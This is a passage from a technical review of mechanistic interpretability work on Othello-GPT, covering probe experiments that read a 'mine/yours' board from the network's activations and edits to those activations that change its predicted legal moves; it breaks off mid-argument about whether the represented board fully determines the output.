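# Othello and chess sequence models: board representations found, move choice not fully explained

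## The games, the networks and what a full explanation would need

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts the next move in a game of Othello from the moves already played. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built it for *Emergent World Representations* to study what language models learn from predicting the next word of a text. Researchers disagree about whether these models learn correlations between words, known as surface statistics, or some internal record of the things the text describes. Nobody can write down the true state of affairs behind every sentence of ordinary text, but the moves of a board game determine exactly what is on each square. If a network trained only on move lists represents the board in its internal numbers, researchers can compare that board with the real one, square by square.

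In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on transcripts of chess games. It mostly predicted legal moves, as if it kept track of the pieces, but they did not look for a representation of the board inside the network. Li and colleagues did, using Othello because its rules and positions are simpler than those of chess, though it still has far too many possible games to memorise. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks.

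### Othello, and why one move changes distant squares

Two players play Othello on an 8 × 8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. According to the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, Black moves first. To move, a player places a disc on an empty square so that a straight row of opposing discs (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) lies between it and another disc of the player's own colour, then flips every disc outflanked this way. Players must move if they can flip at least one disc; otherwise they forfeit the turn. The game ends when neither side can move, and the majority colour wins. The game starts with four discs on the board and discs are never removed, so it lasts at most 60 moves.

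The first two moves of the Federation's sample game show why Othello is awkward for a network that receives only moves. Letters stand for columns and numbers for rows.

| Moment | Black discs | White discs | Legal next moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | D5, E4 | D4, E5 | Black: C4, D3, E6, F5 |
| After Black C4 | C4, D4, D5, E4 | E5 | White: C3, C5, E3 |
| After White C3 | C4, D5, E4 | C3, D4, E5 | Black: C2, D3, E6, F5 |

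Black's disc on C4 traps the white disc on D4 between two black discs, C4 and E4, so D4 turns black. If White could have moved from the starting position, its options would have been C5, D6, E3 and F4. The flip removes D6 and F4, which both needed a white disc on D4, and makes C3 legal, because the black disc on D4 now lies between C3 and the white disc on E5. White plays C3, and D4 turns white again.

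So D4, a square on which nobody has played, has changed colour twice in two moves. The occupied squares are easy to work out from a move list, because they are the four central squares and any square named in the list. But a square's colour depends on which discs stood where at each later move. Li and colleagues note that occupancy is a linear function of the input moves, while the full board state generally is not. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who took up the model soon after its release, considers the Othello board much harder to calculate than the chess board because chess pieces keep their colour.

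Working out the legal moves from the board is simpler. A square is a legal move if it is empty and if, in at least one of the eight directions, there is an unbroken row of one or more opposing discs with one of the player's own discs at the end. Li and colleagues describe this as OR-logic on top of AND-logic, because every condition must hold within a direction but only one direction has to meet them.

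*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) sorts illegal Othello moves into three kinds: moves to an occupied square, moves to an empty square that flank no opposing discs, and moves that only the opponent could legally make at that moment. The last kind matters because the move list gives squares without colours, so the network must also compute whose turn it is.

### What happens inside a transformer

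Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words in a language model and moves in Othello-GPT. The network looks up a vector of 512 numbers for each token. Each position has a residual stream, a running total that starts as this vector and to which every later component adds its output. The numbers computed while the network processes a particular game are called activations. Training sets the weights, or parameters, which then stay the same from game to game.

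Each layer then does two things. First come the attention heads. For a given position, a head computes how much weight to put on that position and on each earlier one, forms a weighted sum of information from their residual streams, and adds the result to the stream at the given position. Attention is the only route by which information passes between positions. Then comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector scaled by the outcome. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write the two steps in this form, where x is the residual stream at the start of a layer:

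x_mid = x + (sum of the outputs of the attention heads)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer, a linear map turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible move, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

Every layer adds to the same running total, so one can also apply that final map after an earlier layer to see how the prediction develops. When Nanda and colleagues did this, the highest-scored move was illegal in 21.5% of cases after the first layer, 4.9% after the fifth and 0.1% after the eighth.

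A programmer would keep a board in memory and update it after each move. A transformer cannot do that, because it processes all positions in parallel, one layer at a time, and a layer working on position 20 can use only what the previous layer produced for position 19. A chain of updates from move to move can therefore be no longer than the number of layers. Nanda and colleagues note that a network that worked this way would need 60 layers, one for each move of the longest game, but Othello-GPT has only eight. It must therefore compute the board after every move in parallel, by some shorter route. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda admitted that he did not see how to build such a network by hand.

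### Othello-GPT: size, training and error rates

The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc (the four central squares are full from the start). The version that Li and colleagues released has a 61st token, which Nanda describes as a token for passing. The network has 8 layers, each with 8 attention heads and 2,048 MLP neurons, and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. It takes the first 59 moves of a game and predicts the next move after each one.

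The parameter count follows from the layer count and the width. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the usual approximation, 12 × layers × width², and *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) explains the 12. Within a layer, attention needs three sets of weights to read from the stream and one to write back to it, each amounting to width² parameters. The MLP is four times as wide as the stream and needs weights in both directions, which adds 8 × width². For Othello-GPT:

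8 × 12 × 512² = 25,165,824

The approximation leaves out the token vectors and some minor terms; Cao and colleagues give the total as 25.3 million parameters. Two thirds of the weights in the approximation are in the MLPs. The model is tiny by the standards of language models, but explaining it neuron by neuron would still mean explaining 16,384 neurons.

Li and colleagues gave the network no information about the game. Each token is an arbitrary index, so nothing in the input marks two squares as neighbours or indicates that there is a board. They trained the main version on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. Their paper says the games were sampled uniformly from the ends of the game tree, which would favour moves that lead to many possible endings, whereas Nanda says each move was picked uniformly at random from the legal ones. Nanda's description fits the trained network's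 behaviour better, because in the games he examined all legal moves got nearly the same probability, with a natural logarithm around −2 (roughly one in seven), while illegal moves sat around −11 (less than one in fifty thousand). The training also used dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random. Nanda suspects that this built in redundancy, which would make it harder to learn what a component does by disabling it.

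Li and colleagues trained a second version on championship games between human players. They used four fifths of their 140,526 games, which was well under a hundredth of the number of synthetic games.

Legality was tested on games that the network had not seen in training, by checking after every move whether its highest-scoring next move was legal. That move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for a network with untrained weights. The championship games were far fewer and far less varied than the random ones, and this comparison cannot show whether either difference, or something else, caused the gap between the two trained versions. Nanda and colleagues measured an error rate of 0.1% for the model trained on random games, using their own test set, which is higher than the original 0.01% but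 still low.

Checking only whether the top move is legal is a lenient test. If two legal moves remain and a model gives each a probability of 46%, with the other 8% spread over illegal squares, the top move is still legal and the test misses the error. Cao and colleagues measured the total probability on illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games. It stays low for most of the game but rises as the board fills, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

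Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained a fresh network of the same shape on ordinary Othello and scored its whole output distribution. Their measure is

α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U)

where P is the ideal prediction (equal probability for every legal move), Q is the network's prediction, U is a blind guess over all moves, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. A perfect prediction scores 1 and a blind guess 0. The network scored 0.995. Taken together, these figures describe a network that is very close to the rules without quite following them, and that is at its weakest late in the game.

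### Could the network have memorised its games?

A low error rate might come from memorization. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a new network on 20 million games that excluded one of Black's four possible opening moves. They call these moves C5, D6, E3 and F4 (their labelling of the board differs from the Federation's), and they left out every game that opens with C5, a quarter of the game tree. The new network's top move was illegal 0.02% of the time on sequences it had never seen.

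That rules out the idea that the network looks up stored move lists, but not other kinds of memory. Li and colleagues concede in a footnote that different move orders can lead to the same board, so some test boards may have come up in training by another route. They answer that the network receives only moves and never a board, which is fair as far as recall of the input goes. The four openings are also mirror images or rotations of one another, so the quarter of games left out of training contained new sequences but no new kinds of position. And a network could do well on unfamiliar games by combining many small regularities, each covering a few squares, without learning a general rule.

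Behaviour alone can mislead in another way. Cao and colleagues report a result by Vafa and colleagues on the network trained on championship games. After two different openings that lead to the same board, this network can predict a move after one but not after the other. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not show this weakness. Networks that play mostly legal moves in typical games can therefore work quite differently inside, which is why researchers examine their internals.

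### Legal moves and good moves

The main Othello-GPT predicts legal moves, and its training on random games did not reward good ones. Every legal move in a random game is equally likely to come next, so the ideal output spreads probability evenly over the legal squares, and the network comes close to that. Its top-scored move scores only slightly higher than the other legal moves, for reasons unrelated to strategy. Explaining how Othello-GPT "chooses a move" therefore means explaining how it separates legal squares from illegal ones.

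A chess engine has to pick a strong move from perhaps thirty legal ones, and a full explanation has to account for why it prefers that move. The random-game version of Othello-GPT only has to predict which moves are legal. The championship version falls between the two, since it imitates people who were trying to win. Most of the detailed work on mechanisms concerns the random-game version, so its successes are on the easier problem.

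Some chess networks take a list of moves as input, as Othello-GPT does, and have to infer the position. Others, such as AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, receive the board directly, so it is unsurprising to find the pieces represented in their activations. The more interesting question is what these networks compute from the position.

### Five questions

Showing that a network represents the board is not enough to explain how it plays. A full explanation would also have to answer several separate questions, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

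1. Can one read the board from the activations? Researchers test this with probes, small classifiers that they train to name the content of each square. Success establishes what Chawla and colleagues call a world model in the interpretability sense, an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state behind the data. That is a weaker claim than it may sound, because it does not require the network to be able to simulate the game forward.

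2. Does the network use it? Information can sit in the activations as a by-product. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, draw on recent philosophical work to argue that an internal feature counts as a representation of something only if it plays a causal role in the relevant behaviour and the system exploits it in a way that explains its success. To show this, one has to change the feature and see whether the predicted moves change to match.

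3. How does the network compute the board? Chawla and colleagues define a game by its starting position and two rules, and the first of these, the update rule, takes a board and a move and gives the next board. It specifies what the right answer is after each move. It cannot be the network's procedure in any direct sense, given eight layers and up to 60 moves, so the procedure has to be found by looking at heads and neurons.

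4. How does the board yield a move? The second rule, the validation rule, takes a board and gives the set of legal moves. The two come apart: one of the variants that Chawla and colleagues designed keeps Othello's validation rule but flips only the outermost two discs of a flanked row. A researcher could thus explain one half of Othello-GPT and be in the dark about the other. In a chess engine there is a further step, from the legal moves to the preferred one.

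5. Is the explanation complete? A handful of well-understood neurons may account for many predictions and still leave most of the 25 million parameters unexplained. Researchers disagree about the criterion, but on any of the candidates it asks for more than a correct story about selected parts.

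## Reading the board from Othello-GPT's activations

Li and colleagues looked for the board in Othello-GPT's activations by training a probe, or small classifier, for each square. The probe's input, x, is the residual stream after a given layer at a given point in the game, a list of 512 numbers. Researchers replay the game to find out what is on the square, then adjust the probe's weights to bring its answers closer to the true state. Othello-GPT's own weights stay fixed. Li and colleagues trained their probes on 80% of the examples and measured errors on the rest.

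The simplest kind is the linear probe:

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

W holds three rows of 512 weights, one each for black, white and empty. Each row produces a weighted sum of the activations, and the softmax turns the three sums into probabilities. A row also defines a direction in the space of activations. The further x lies along the "black" direction compared with the other two, the more probable black becomes. The whole board takes 64 × 3 = 192 directions. Adding the same amount to all three sums doesn't change the probabilities, so two directions per square are enough. Nanda points out that the board still takes up 128 of the stream's 512 dimensions, which is a large share.

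A non-linear probe has an extra layer:

p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

Here W₂ computes a set of weighted sums, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₁ combines the results. This is a small neural network that can detect combinations no single weighted sum can.

### What a probe's accuracy means

The move list determines every square, so any activations from which the moves can be recovered trivially contain the board too. Nanda describes the extreme case, in which the "probe" is a powerful model that extracts the moves and works out the board from scratch. A high probe score is therefore interesting only to the extent that the probe is too simple to compute the board, which means the network must have computed it.

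A probe's accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. Averaged over a game, about 30 of the 64 squares are empty, so a probe that always predicts "empty" is right about 47% of the time. Occupied squares are easy to identify from the moves, but a player also needs to know their colours. A probe that identified every occupied square and guessed the colours at random would still be right about 73% of the time.

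*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), a preprint on how to interpret probe scores, calculates a stricter baseline. Garg gave classifiers a summary of the moves that included which player had placed each disc but did not simulate any flips, and they reached 80% accuracy. By this baseline, only the part of a score above roughly 80% is evidence that a network has kept track of flips, which are what make Othello hard.

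### The first result: only non-linear probes worked

Li and colleagues trained both kinds of probe after each of the eight layers, on the two trained versions of Othello-GPT and on a network with random weights. The table gives the probes' error rates in percent.

| After layer | Untrained, linear | Untrained, non-linear | Championship games, linear | Championship games, non-linear | Random games, linear | Random games, non-linear |
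|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.2 | 12.8 | 21.9 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 25.4 | 23.8 | 10.3 | 20.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 25.5 | 23.7 | 9.5 | 20.4 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 9.4 | 20.6 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 26.0 | 23.6 | 9.8 | 21.1 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 26.2 | 23.7 | 10.5 | 21.6 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 26.2 | 23.8 | 11.4 | 22.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 26.4 | 24.3 | 12.4 | 23.1 | 4.6 |

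The error of linear probes never fell below 20%, only a modest improvement on the untrained network and about the same as that of Garg's classifiers without any flips. Non-linear probes had errors as low as 1.7%. These differences are far too large to be noise, since the standard deviation over 100 repetitions was at most 0.1 percentage points.

Non-linear probes of moderate size were most accurate on squares that had been in their current state for some time, but not for very long. Li and colleagues interpret this as uncertainty after a square changes, followed later by some forgetting.

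Li and co-authors concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board in an essentially non-linear way. This mattered beyond Othello because much work on reverse-engineering neural networks assumes that they store features as directions, which later layers can pick out with a weighted sum. According to Nanda, Chris Olah had already predicted that the probe was computing something on top of an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation really was non-linear.

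### Whose disc, not which colour

Nanda found the linear representation after noticing that some neurons fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another when Black was to move, and to the same pair with the colours swapped when White was to move. This pattern makes little sense if the network represents discs by colour, but good sense if the neuron detects an opponent's disc on the first square and the current player's disc on the second.

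Nanda and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to label each square as mine, yours or empty instead of black, white or empty, where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. Accuracy rose from 90.9% at the earliest layer they measured to 99.6% at the seventh, then fell to 99.5%. Their linear probes for black, white and empty never exceeded 75%. Both sets of probes were linear and used the same network's activations, so the change of labels explains the improvement.

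The reason is a small piece of arithmetic. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. Let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. Write the colour as c, with +1 for black and −1 for white. Then

c = m × t

Suppose the network stores m and t as directions. A linear probe for colour can then only compute a score a·m + b·t + k, with fixed weights a, b and k. The score must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones in all four combinations of m and t.

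| Disc | To move | m | t | Colour | Condition on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | +1 | +1 | Black | a + b + k > 0 |
| Mine | White | +1 | −1 | White | a − b + k < 0 |
| Yours | Black | −1 | +1 | White | −a + b + k < 0 |
| Yours | White | −1 | −1 | Black | −a − b + k > 0 |

Adding the two conditions for black discs gives 2k > 0, and adding the two for white discs gives 2k < 0, so no choice of weights satisfies all four. If the four cases are equally common, m and t are each uncorrelated with colour, so a linear probe can use only whether the square is occupied.

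A non-linear probe has no such trouble, because

m × t = ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1

for all four cases. Two hidden units per square are enough. Nanda guessed that Li and colleagues' probe had learned something of this sort, reading off "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour" and combining them.

The arithmetic also implies that colour should be linearly readable if we use only positions where the same player is to move, because t is then constant and c is just m or −m. When Nanda trained one probe on Black's turns and another on White's, each was nearly perfect on the middle part of the game, and the two were almost exact negatives of each other. With its answers reversed, the Black-to-move probe also worked fairly well on White's turns, though less well in the corners.

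In hindsight, coding discs as "mine" or "yours" is the obvious choice for this task, because the rule for legal moves distinguishes only the player's own discs from the opponent's. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal squares stay the same. A network that uses this coding can learn one rule for both players instead of a separate rule for each colour.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and got nearly the same figures, about 75% for "black" and "white" at every layer and between 90.8% and 99.5% for "mine" and "yours". So the result is not specific to the network that Li and colleagues released.

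These percentages are per square. An accuracy of 90.9% means nearly six wrong squares on a board of 64, while 99.6% means about one wrong square in every four boards. Nanda and colleagues also found that their probes became less accurate towards the end of the game.

This episode shows that a failed probe proves little. Li and colleagues' linear probes failed because they were trained to predict a property that the network does not store linearly, and Li and colleagues could not have learned this from the error rates. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They add that whether a representation counts as linear depends on the choice of property. For example, a neuron that tracked the square of the distance between two objects would be a non-linear representation of distance but a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law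 of gravitation.

### Flipped discs

Nanda and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify which discs the latest move had flipped. Each move flips few discs, so a probe could achieve high accuracy by always predicting "not flipped". They therefore reported F1, which combines the share of predicted flips that are real with the share of real flips that the probe finds. F1 rose from 74.8 out of 100 at the earliest layer to 97.1 at the sixth.

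This feature is more surprising to find than the board. A program that updated the board move by move would need to compute which discs to flip, but Othello-GPT's eight layers are too few to work through the game that way. Nanda and colleagues treat the feature as a hint about how the network computes the board, but they don't claim to know what it means.

Flips also look different in mine/yours coding, where a disc's label changes when the turn passes unless the disc has just been flipped. When Black opens with C4 and White replies C3, the disc on D4 changes colour twice, but it always belongs to the opponent of the player about to move, so its label stays "yours". The disc on E5 stays white, so its label goes from "yours" to "mine" and back.

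### Did the probes compute the board themselves?

The standard objection to probing is that a strong enough probe learns the task instead of reading the answer. This was partly true of Li and colleagues' non-linear probes. The network stored whose disc was on each square, and the probe apparently converted this to a colour. Olah's prediction was correct. But converting to a colour is trivial compared with working out the flips, and there are several reasons to think the network worked those out itself.

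The first reply is that non-linear probes of the same design made about 26% errors at every layer of an untrained network, roughly what one would expect from knowing the occupied squares and guessing the colours. If the probes could compute flips from whatever traces of the moves they found, they should have done better. However, an untrained network scrambles the moves, and a trained one might arrange them so that a small probe could compute the flips.

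On the random-game network, the non-linear probe's error falls from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh. The probe has the same form at each layer, so the improvement must come from what the intervening layers compute.

The linear result is the best reply, because a weighted sum can do so little. Garg puts a number on it by measuring how much of the distance between the no-flips baseline and a perfect score a probe covers:

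share recovered = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

For mine/yours labels, the baseline accuracy is 81% and the linear probe reaches 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. For black/white labels, the linear probe scores 74%, below the baseline of 80%, so its share of the gap is negative (−30%), and disc placement alone accounts for everything it gets right. Garg's non-linear probe for black/white labels closed only 45% of the gap, although the 98.3% accuracy that Li and colleagues reported would close about 90%. The baseline uses a summary of the moves, and a richer summary might raise it, but a linear probe could hardly get from 81% to 99% unless the activations already encoded the effects of flips.

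Nanda and colleagues also probed an untrained network as a baseline, and the probe scored between 34% and 37%. Always answering "empty" would score higher over a whole game, so the low score probably reflects how they set up or trained that probe. Li and colleagues' baseline is therefore the more useful comparison.

### How the network arranges the squares

A set of 64 separate probes says nothing about how the network organises the board as a whole. Two later experiments addressed this.

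*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests whether the network keeps more than one copy of the board. The researchers trained linear probes on the activations after layer 5 and got 99.4% accuracy. They then removed the two directions each probe used and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes scored 33%, no better than guessing among three answers, so the researchers concluded that the representation is unique. The test looks only for linear copies at one layer, so it does not rule out a second copy in some other form.

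Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether the 192 directions have anything in common. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each kind of content (mine, yours or empty), shared across the board. It maps the activations to a matrix B and scores each combination as

score = rᵀ B f

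This probe used 52 numbers per square and 2 per kind of content. It reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes. Ordinary compression of the linear probes to the same size reached only 85%, so the probe stays accurate at this size because it represents squares and contents separately.

The arrangement of the learned square vectors also resembles the board. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were its real neighbours on the board. Distances in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in similarity between pairs of square vectors. To check how much of this came from the method, Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations, in which each square and content had a random code. That probe also reached 99% accuracy on its own data, but board distances explained 24% of the variation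 in similarity between its square vectors. So part of the geometry comes from the probe and from the statistics of Othello positions, and near-perfect probe accuracy is not evidence of geometry in the model. Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT itself builds the board out of separate square and content vectors.

### Other architectures

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, also worry that probes can pick up spurious correlations and miss the board's overall arrangement, and they tried to avoid using board labels. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello games: GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Some of these, unlike Othello-GPT, have a separate encoder that reads the input. After training on the full set of random games, all seven chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time.

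They then looked for a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's on the same games. They did this both with and without information about which activations came from the same position. After mapping, the average cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the pair of models and the data. These results do not include the abstract's figure of up to 99%.

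Yuan and Søgaard seem to overstate this result when they call it stronger evidence for an internal board than the probes provide. Similar activations show that the models have learned something in common, but that could be the latest move, the stage of the game or the list of occupied squares rather than the board. The study also gives no scores for an untrained network for comparison. And the aligned models had each seen only 20,000 games, after which those trained on random games still chose illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time. The study does add that architectures other than Othello-GPT's can learn near-perfect legal play, and that a linear map can roughly match the activations of quite different architectures.

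### Readable does not mean used

A probe finds only a correlation between activations and the state of each square, so none of these results shows that Othello-GPT uses a board representation to predict moves.

Hazineh and colleagues found a case where a network seems to carry a readable board without using it. They trained a network with one layer and one attention head, which still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes read the board from one-layer networks with roughly 91% accuracy, about the same as after the first layer of the eight-layer network. But when they altered the board in the activations of one-layer networks, the predicted moves did not change to match. Only the final linear map to the logits follows the single layer, and because legality depends on combinations of squares, that map could do little with a board even if one was there.

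Probes recovered the board from the last two of Othello-GPT's eight layers with 99.5% accuracy, about as well as from any other layer. Yet editing the activations in those two layers had no effect on the next move, while editing them in the middle layers did.

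## Changing the board inside the model: what interventions prove

To test whether Othello-GPT uses the board that probes can read, researchers keep the move list the same but alter the network's activations partway through a run, so that a probe reads a different disc on one square. If the network then predicts the legal moves of the altered board, its later layers must be using information from whatever the researchers altered.

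### Editing by gradient descent

Li and colleagues made their edits with the help of their non-linear probes. This time they kept a probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations instead. They picked a target board B′ that differed from the real one on a single square, calculated the loss L (how far the probe's answer was from B′), and moved the activations x a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

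x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's answer and α sets the size of the step. After several steps, the probe reads the target board.

Li and colleagues changed only the activations at the latest move, where the network predicts the next one. The activations at earlier moves stayed the same, so attention heads in later layers could still copy information about the real board from them. In one example, the researchers flipped the disc on C4 after layer 5, but after layer 6 the probe decoded the original colour again. They therefore repeated the edit after each layer, from a chosen starting layer to the last, and the change to C4 then persisted.

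Starting the edits at layer 4, for five in all, worked best. Starting earlier disturbs activations that do not yet hold a reliable board. Starting very late changes the board the probe decodes but leaves too few layers to turn that board into new moves, which would explain why editing the last two layers had no effect in Hazineh and colleagues' experiments.

The same 512 numbers encode all 64 squares, so changing them to flip one disc can also disturb others. Li and colleagues tried penalizing changes to the other 63 squares, but this did not clearly help.

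### Editing by adding a direction

With mine/yours coding the board is linear, and an edit becomes a single addition. Nanda and colleagues used

x′ = x + αp

where p is the linear probe's direction for the desired content of a square and α is the strength of the push. To turn an opponent's disc on D4 into one of the player's own, they add the direction for "D4 is mine". To erase the disc, they add the direction for "D4 is empty". They do this at every layer.

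Adding a fixed direction is easier to interpret than the gradient method. Gradient descent can find a different change for every position, and it is hard to say what those changes have in common. The fixed direction depends only on the layer, the square and the square's content. If adding it works across many games, that is good evidence that the later layers read the square's content from roughly that direction.

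Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers, and they offer two possible reasons. The residual stream still contains what earlier layers wrote, so later layers may keep using the old information. Or later components may compensate for the change, a form of self-repair that other researchers have observed in language models.

Editing one layer is sometimes enough to change the model's predicted moves. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a network of the same design on 5 million random games and flipped two discs at once by adding directions at layer 4 only. In the example shown, the newly illegal moves disappeared from the predictions, and the newly legal ones got about the same probability as the other legal moves.

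### How to score an edit

Both teams compared the network's top N moves with the legal moves on the edited board, where N is the number of those legal moves. The score is the number of false positives (illegal moves in the top N) plus false negatives (legal moves missing from the top N).

For example, after Black opens with C4, White's legal moves are C3, C5 and E3. Suppose an experimenter edits the activations so that the disc on D4 is white again. On the edited board White can play B4, C5, D6, E3 or F4, so N is 5. If the network's five highest-scoring squares are B4, C3, C5, D6 and E3, then C3 is a false positive and F4 a false negative, and the score is 2. Without the edit, C3, C5 and E3 would rank highest, and the score would be from 2 to 6, depending on which illegal squares ranked fourth and fifth.

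The two lists are equally long, so each wrong square in the top N leaves out a correct one, making two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at most 6 in 100 cases contained a mistake.

Checking only the network's top move would not have been an adequate test of the edits, because they changed the set of legal moves by only about two squares on average and the original top move would often still be legal.

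### What the edits achieved

Each row of the table gives the average number of errors over 1,000 cases. The first two rows are from Nanda and colleagues, and the third is from Li and colleagues.

| Edit | No edit | Gradient descent | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Flip a disc, giving a board that no legal game reaches | 2.59 | 0.06 | not reported |

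Both methods remove about 96% of the errors when flipping a disc, and adding a direction removes over 99% when erasing one.

The unreachable boards are a stricter test because they never came up in training. An edit therefore can't work by pushing the activations towards those of a familiar position whose legal moves the network has in effect memorised, as it might on an ordinary board. The D4 example is one such board, because Black's move to C4 always flips D4. But an unreachable board is still made up of ordinary short rows of discs, so a network that had learned many separate local patterns, rather than a general rule, could also pass this test.

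Nanda and colleagues also edited the feature that marks which discs the latest move flipped. They picked one of those discs at random, subtracted its "flipped" direction, and checked whether the network predicted the moves that would be legal if that disc had not flipped. Errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486. The feature therefore affects the network's next-move prediction, but removing it changes the board much less reliably than editing the disc's owner does.

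Later experiments repeated the main result. Lee and colleagues got close to zero errors on 1,000 new cases, even when they changed several squares at once. Chawla and colleagues edited networks they had trained on both ordinary Othello and a variant with different rules. Directions learned from one game's positions worked nearly as well for editing the other game's board, even for a variant whose directions were only moderately similar to the originals (a cosine similarity of about 0.67). A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that a probe has found the exact direction the network uses.

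### Do the moves follow the edited board?

To find out which squares matter for a particular move, Li and colleagues edited one square at a time in the network's internal board and recorded how far the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about strategy.

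The effects of the edits also fit the rules of Othello. When a move would flip several discs in a row, only editing the first disc had an effect. Changing the owner of the second would leave the move legal, because that disc would then close off a shorter row. When a move was legal along two lines, editing one of them did not rule the move out.

In one of Baldwin's failed edits, flipping the disc on A1 should have left the legal moves unchanged, but the network wrongly gave B4 a low probability. The probe showed that the edit had also flipped B2, because the directions for the two squares overlap. The prediction made sense on the board with both discs flipped, so the moves still matched the board encoded in the activations.

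An accurate probe does not guarantee that an edit will work, so the success of the board edits is a separate finding from the high probe accuracy. Baldwin trained another network on games whose players favoured one corner of the board. A probe identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy, but pushing the network's activations along the probe's directions never fully reversed the preference, and pushing harder made legal and illegal moves about equally likely. A probe on the network trained without that preference reached 93%, so much of the accuracy probably came from where the discs were.

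### From changing the moves to choosing them

Published accounts draw conclusions of different strengths from these experiments. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes the vector edit to show that the represented board "causally determines the model's outputs". *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) is more cautious and calls such edits strong evidence that the network "computes and uses" a stand-in for the board. The full argument has five steps:

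1. The probe's directions track what is on each square.
2. Pushing the activations along one of these directions changes the predicted moves.
3. The new predictions are the legal moves of the edited board.
4. So the later layers take information about the board from these directions, and this information influences the moves.
5. So the network chooses its moves by consulting its board.

The accuracy of the linear probes supports the first step. The edits also help answer the worry, repeated in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that Li and colleagues' non-linear probes computed the board themselves. If only the probe had computed the board, gradient descent could still have found activations that changed the probe's output, but there would be no reason for the network's moves to change in the same way.

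The error scores establish the second and third steps. The third matters because many changes to a network's activations alter its output, often just by damaging the network. Here, the changes produced a specific set of moves that the experimenters had worked out beforehand from the rules. The fourth step is therefore well supported, at least for the network trained on random games.

The fifth step doesn't follow. An edit shows that the board representation can influence the moves, but not that it is the only influence, or even the main one in an ordinary game. Suppose that a move's score is the sum of two parts:

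score = (contribution from the represented board) + (contribution from everything else)

An edit changes the first part. If the edit is strong enough, the first part outweighs the second and the predictions match the edited board, however much the second part contributes in a normal run. Both parts have learned to predict legal moves, so they usually agree in a normal run, and the output alone cannot show how much each one contributes.

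This matters because experimenters choose how strong each intervention is. Chawla and colleagues edited all eight layers at once and warn that this "may over-intervene". Lee and colleagues tried strengths from 0.25 to 2.5 separately for each test case. Their near-zero errors show that almost every case has a strength that works, which is a weaker result than one strength working for all cases.

Three members of the original Othello-GPT team later made this distinction precise. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, split a network at some layer. Let z be the activations there, g(z) the board that a probe reads from them, and f(z) the output that the remaining layers produce. The board is causally complete if there is a function φ such that

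f(z) = φ(g(z))

In that case the represented board fixes the output, and nothing else in the activations makes any difference. A weaker condition requires only that the board predict some aspect of the output. If h picks out that aspect, then

h(f(z)) = φ(g(z))

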